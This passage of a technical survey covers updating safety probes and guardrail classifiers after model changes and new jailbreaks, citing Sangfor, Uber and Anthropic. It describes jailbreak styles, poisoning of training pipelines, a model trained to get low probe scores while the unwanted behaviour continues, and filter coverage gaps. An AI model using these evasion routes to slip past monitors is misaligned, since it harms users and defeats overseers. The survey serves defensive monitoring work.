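After an update, the team should first test the old probe on stored harmful and harmless prompts. If only the false positive rate has changed, it should reset the threshold. If AUC has fallen, it should try realignment, then train a new probe if the realigned one still misses too much. A team with too many probes to test at once can start with the riskiest. Duan built a predictor that ranks them using information available before the update. When only 30% of cases could be rechecked, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the large performance drops than simpler methods did.

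Reusing old labelled prompts often reduces the labelling needed to train a new probe. A request for help with a cyberattack is harmful whichever model receives it, so its label still applies when the prompt is run through the new model. Labels on replies may not carry over, because the updated model may answer the same prompt differently. In a small test of 12 cases, Duan found that probes reading replies lost more AUC than probes reading prompts (0.082 against 0.030). Retraining mainly takes compute, since activations saved from the old model can no longer serve as training data.

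Realignment can at best restore an old probe to its earlier performance. Handling a new attack or a change in the rules requires training on new examples, so if a new jailbreak appears in the same week as a model update, the team may as well retrain the probe.

Retraining is also necessary when developers use a probe's score as a training target for the watched model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that an unchanged probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. It proposes continually refitting the probe to the current model during training. Realigning the old probe would be risky here because the model has been trained to get low scores from it.

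Replacing the watched model with an unrelated one usually means starting again, because the two models' activations may not even have the same number of dimensions. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, offer a possible stopgap. They describe each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors:

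r(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(aₖ))]

Here g(x) joins the activations from all layers, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors. Rotating all the activations together leaves these angles unchanged, and the list has k numbers whatever the size of the model. Probes trained on these angles held up better than standard probes after LoRA and QLoRA fine-tuning.

The probes also worked on other models without new labels, though less well. On one set of safety prompts, the average AUC was 0.949 on the model used for training and 0.864 on a different one. On two newer models, it was only 0.63 (Gemma-3-12B) and 0.58 (GPT-OSS-20B), although these estimates are uncertain because the models gave few unsafe replies. A team could use such a probe while training a replacement, but should first test it on labelled examples from the new model.

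## Reports from guardrails in use

A few companies have described how they update guardrails that customers already use. The most detailed account is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells a guardrail to businesses such as banks. It covers six updates that Sangfor made between April and June 2026. Before then, Sangfor's staff found attacks, labelled examples and retrained the guardrail by hand, and could handle only three or four new threats a month. The company has since automated most of this work.

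### From a missed attack to a new model

Sangfor's guardrail is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that labels each request or exchange as harmful or harmless. An update has seven steps:

1. Staff learn of a failure from customers, in-house attack exercises, research papers or security forums.
2. A security team confirms it, describes where the line between harmful and harmless lies, and supplies at least 30 examples.
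3. Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmless, usually split between Chinese and English.
4. Other automated checks look for wrong labels and gaps in coverage, and send faulty examples back for repair.
5. The system discards some of the examples that the current guardrail already handles well.
6. It trains a new guardrail from the original base model, using the examples kept from this round and every earlier one.
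7. It tests the new guardrail and decides whether to release it.

Some failures are hard to notice because the prompts look ordinary and only the topic is new. To find them, Sangfor computes an embedding φ(x) of each conversation x and measures how far it is from the ten most similar training examples:

s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

Here x′ runs over those ten examples. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples, which are scored against each other. It groups these conversations and sends any group of at least 30 to the security team, which decides whether the group is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. Customers still report most of these gaps. One bank, for example, noticed that the guardrail was letting through requests for help with gambling.

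The harmless examples in step 3 are meant to prevent the false alarms that Akhi's classifier produced on encoded prompts. For a new jailbreak style, the system rewrites both harmful and harmless requests in that style. For a new topic, every harmless example is about that topic. For example, a question about how banks can detect illegal money flows balances one about how to bet on a dice game.

### Training on the guardrail's own mistakes

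To choose which examples to keep in step 5, the system runs each one through the current guardrail eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less. The system keeps every hard example. For the label that the guardrail handles better, it adds one easy example for every two hard ones. For the other label, it adds one for every four.

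The old guardrail caught only 42.6% of harmful requests about gambling. The reported totals imply that 1,520 harmful and 560 harmless examples were hard, so the system added 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, for a total of 2,740.

Sangfor compared this mixture with three others on two of the threats. The table gives true positive rates (TPR) and false positive rates (FPR).

| New examples used | Gambling, TPR | Gambling, FPR | Role-play, TPR | Role-play, FPR |
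|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first guardrail) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard, with more easy ones on the weaker side | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| Hard, with more easy ones on the stronger side | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Training only on hard examples lowered detection by 7 to 8 points compared with training on all examples. One reason is that hard examples are skewed towards one label. In the gambling batch, 73% of them were harmful. This skew can explain the extra false alarms but not the missed attacks. Another likely reason is that the new guardrail is trained from the base model, so it still has to learn the cases that were easy for the old one.

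The chosen mixture did about as well as the full 4,000 examples, so its main benefit is a smaller training set. Even that benefit may be slight, because the first guardrail trained on about 200,000 examples. If every new version also trains on those, discarding 30–50% of six batches shrinks the total by only 3–5%. A team copying this system could probably skip this step and lose little, but it should not train on hard cases alone.

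### The release rule and six rounds of results

The decision in step 7 depends on the F1 score, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms:

- If the new guardrail scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates more examples and tries again.
- If it scores at least 95 and has not dropped by more than 5 points on any earlier threat, the system releases it.
- Otherwise, the guardrail gets a round of reinforcement learning on all the data so far, with a larger penalty for missed attacks than for false alarms, and then another test.

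After a second failure, staff take over. Two of the six updates needed the reinforcement learning, which raised F1 from 92.7 to 96.7 on one threat and from 93.5 to 98.4 on the other.

| Threat, in order of update | F1 before its update | F1 after its update | F1 after all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
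| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests written as equations | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Earlier updates did little to prepare the guardrail for later threats. The largest gain they gave on a later threat was about 11 points, for requests written as equations, and the guardrail still needed examples of those requests. Three of the six threats are new topics rather than new ways to disguise harmful requests, so they change the rules this guardrail must apply. Only retraining or new instructions can teach a guardrail that false claims about territory now count as harmful.

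The scores after each update look too high, because Sangfor appears to have used the same test results to decide whether to release the update. Any guardrail it released would then score at least 95. The scores before each update are probably too low, because Sangfor drew the tests partly from cases its guardrail had got wrong.

Three sets of published attacks provide a more independent check. They contain no harmless prompts, so the guardrail's F1 scores on them convert directly into detection rates. Between the first version and the last, detection rose from about 60% to 89% on attacks in classical Chinese, from 70% to 94% on role-play, and from 56% to 86% on attacks using formal logic. The last version still missed 6% to 14% of the attacks in each set, more than a reader might expect from its F1 scores of 92 to 97.

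The updates caused little forgetting. The largest drop on any threat after the update that targeted it was 1.4 points. On six public benchmarks of general harmful content, average F1 rose from 85.3 to 86.8, and the only benchmark that fell lost 0.2 points. Forgetting was probably low because each version was trained from the base model on all the retained data. Training this way also makes a bad round easy to undo, since the next version inherits nothing from it.

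The release rule gives weaker protection than these results suggest. After the fourth update, one general benchmark dropped from 77.8 to 73.8 before recovering, and the rule could not have blocked a larger drop because it checks only the earlier threats. It also compares each version with only the previous one, so a guardrail could lose 4 points on the same threat at five updates in a row, 20 points in total, and pass every time. A fixed minimum score for each threat would prevent this.

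### Time, staff and the threat that failed

A typical update takes about 16 hours: 2 for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the evidence, 5 to generate examples, 3 to check them, and 6 to train the model on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Some updates also need reinforcement learning, which adds about 8 hours, for a total of 24. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Ordinary training uses 48 processor-hours, and reinforcement learning uses another 64.

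These hours are counted from when staff begin to confirm a threat, so they exclude the time an attack goes unnoticed. They also exclude building the system and the review before release. If an attack circulates for three weeks before a customer reports it, cutting the repair from 90 hours to 16 shortens the total exposure by only about an eighth.

Between April and June, Sangfor needed to add 15 threats. For 14 of them, the new guardrail passed the company's own rule without staff taking over, though passing does not mean that the attacks stopped. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The language models that generate examples write poorly in such languages, and the security team took over after two failed rounds. Sangfor published results for only six of the 15 threats.

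Sangfor kept the human confirmation step to make it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data, which *Rapid Poison* showed was possible in automatic pipelines. An attacker could send 30 similar prompts to form a suspicious group, but would also have to mislead a person. The protection is strongest for the original examples and the description of the threat. Language models check the 4,000 generated examples against that description, so an error in it could spread through the whole batch. Sangfor did not report a test with deliberately corrupted examples.

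### Changing definitions or stored examples

Uber updates the guardrail for its customer-facing AI agents by rewriting text instead of retraining a model, according to *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026). Each agent has a list of requests it should accept and a list it should block. A prompted language model reads these lists and the latest message, then answers "allow" or "block". The agents share one model, so an update changes only an agent's lists. Pal and colleagues also tried a fine-tuned classifier, but it did worse on unfamiliar agents and needed retraining when an agent's job changed.

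Uber may revise a guardrail after a new feature, a new attack or a confirmed error. It first divides its examples into a discovery pool for finding improvements and validation pools for testing them. It keeps near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign in the same pool, so a revision cannot pass by matching copies of the prompts it was based on. An automated tool drafts new wording from errors in the discovery pool, but it cannot change labels or approve its own draft.

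The draft must pass separate tests on clear-cut cases, attacks, and samples of live traffic. After a human review, it runs in shadow mode, checking live messages without affecting users, and then on a limited share of traffic. If it does badly, Uber keeps or restores the previous lists.

On Uber's benchmark, a guardrail given only a generic description of each agent let through 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked, including harmless requests outside the agent's job. Adding a list of allowed requests reduced this to 9.9%, and revising the list once reduced it to 4.7%. False alarms stayed at about 3.7%. The revision drew on mistakes from the same benchmark, so Pal and colleagues also checked the improvement on held-out splits.

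Adding a list of blocked requests further reduced misses, to 2.0%, but raised false alarms from 3.6% to 8.2%. Changing a few lines of text can therefore do as much damage as a bad retraining run, so it needs the same tests.

GuardrailAgent, the research system that compares prompts with known attacks, also adapts without retraining. The operator chooses how often it searches for new material, for example weekly or monthly, but the tests did not compare these intervals. The researchers instead added the collected material in 30 equal steps, and *GuardrailAgent* reports that detection reached the level of other guardrails after one or two steps and kept improving. This is evidence that more examples help, but it does not show how quickly old ones go out of date.

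The system is also slow and expensive. Checking a prompt took 6.8 seconds on average, while Uber's model took a median of under 0.1 seconds in its selection tests. Each query costs $0.006 to $0.009, so a service with a million prompts a day would pay $6,000 to $9,000 daily. Nobody checks the new entries, and the system chooses public datasets partly by popularity, so an attacker might be able to insert bad examples by promoting a dataset.

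| System | What an update changes | What starts an update | Human check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sangfor's guardrail | Model weights | A confirmed new threat | Before training | In use |
| Persona Guardrail | Lists of allowed and blocked requests | A new feature, attack or confirmed error | Before release | In use at Uber |
| GuardrailAgent | Stored attacks and summaries | A regular search or a missed attack | None | Tested only |

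Rewriting lists is quicker and easier to undo than retraining, but it only works if the model can follow the new instructions. Sangfor's much smaller model has to learn each new threat from examples.

### Anthropic's response times

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers to block help with biological weapons. To build them, the company writes a "constitution" of allowed and forbidden uses, generates synthetic conversations from it, and fine-tunes language models on those conversations. Changing the rules therefore means editing the constitution, generating new conversations and retraining the classifiers.

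Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a target of strengthening the classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that adjusting the classifiers can often take 1 to 10 days, while fixing a flaw that requires a new design can take weeks to months. Creating a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes 1 to 2 hours. Deploying it can add days, so faster training would do little to shorten the response time.

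Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier system. It put the prompts in date order, generated variants of the first half and trained a classifier on them. The attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that adding harmless biology examples would reduce it. The later attackers had not faced the retrained classifier, so the test does not show how well they could have adapted to it.

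The company also predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak that works across most questions about these weapons would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which is at most 37 to 73 days a year. Anthropic planned to review its overall safety argument at least once a year, but that review covers the safeguards and is not a retraining schedule.

Retraining alone could not fix some weaknesses. Attackers hid a request in pieces of computer code, or had the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. A classifier that read only the reply could not tell what those words meant. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt. Attackers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the new design, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. At the old rate,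 226,000 attempts would have found about four, so chance could explain the difference. The redesign still makes sense, because retraining could not have let the old reply classifier see the prompt.

Published results can be selective. In July 2026, Anthropic released a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure doesn't cover false alarms or other jailbreaks.

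In August, Anthropic changed the biology classifiers for Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that the system downgraded its service on biology questions 85% less often in Anthropic's tests. Better classifiers could produce that result, but so could a higher threshold that lets more attacks through. A detection rate and a false positive rate from the same version would show which explanation is right.

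The two 2025 reports give targets for responding to jailbreaks but no fixed interval for retraining. The public version of the safeguards report also omits company secrets and details that could help attackers. Its response times are one company's plans, and other laboratories may work differently.

Updating a classifier also does nothing for traffic it never checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback, which about 50,000 people used. A simple way to detect such a gap is to send a known test prompt through every route into the model and check that the classifier blocks it.

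### Counting the attacks that get through

Sangfor, Uber and Anthropic all evaluated their own products. Operators can also respond only to failures that someone notices. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic monitor in which Claude judges the safety of a conversation after each of its replies. Since June 2026, this monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had not identified, and Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers.

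At a 1% false positive rate on Claude Fable 5, this monitor caught 78% of the conversations that a more powerful prompted classifier had marked as possible misuse, and 94% of those marked as urgent. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with that classifier, so these figures leave out any misuse that both the monitor and the classifier missed.

Labelling a random sample of unflagged traffic would give a better estimate, but it takes a lot of work. In the earlier example of a service with a million prompts a day, a monitor that catches 90% of the 1,000 harmful prompts misses 100. At a 1% false positive rate, those 100 are among about 989,000 unflagged prompts, so reviewers would have to read nearly 10,000 on average to find one. Uber's approach takes less work because a stronger model labels sampled messages, without access to the guardrail's decision, and people review only the disagreements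 and some of the agreements. Uber reports that its guardrail wrongly allows fewer than 2% of messages and wrongly blocks fewer than 1%, though Pal and colleagues do not break these rates down by update.

Measuring an update's effect also requires comparing it with the version it replaced. Sangfor compared its versions on stored prompts but did not report running an old version alongside the new one on live traffic. An operator could do this by keeping the old version in shadow mode for a few weeks and labelling the cases where the two disagree. The labels would show which attacks only the new version caught and which false alarms it added. This method would not count attacks that both versions miss, and attackers might change their prompts once the new version began to block them.
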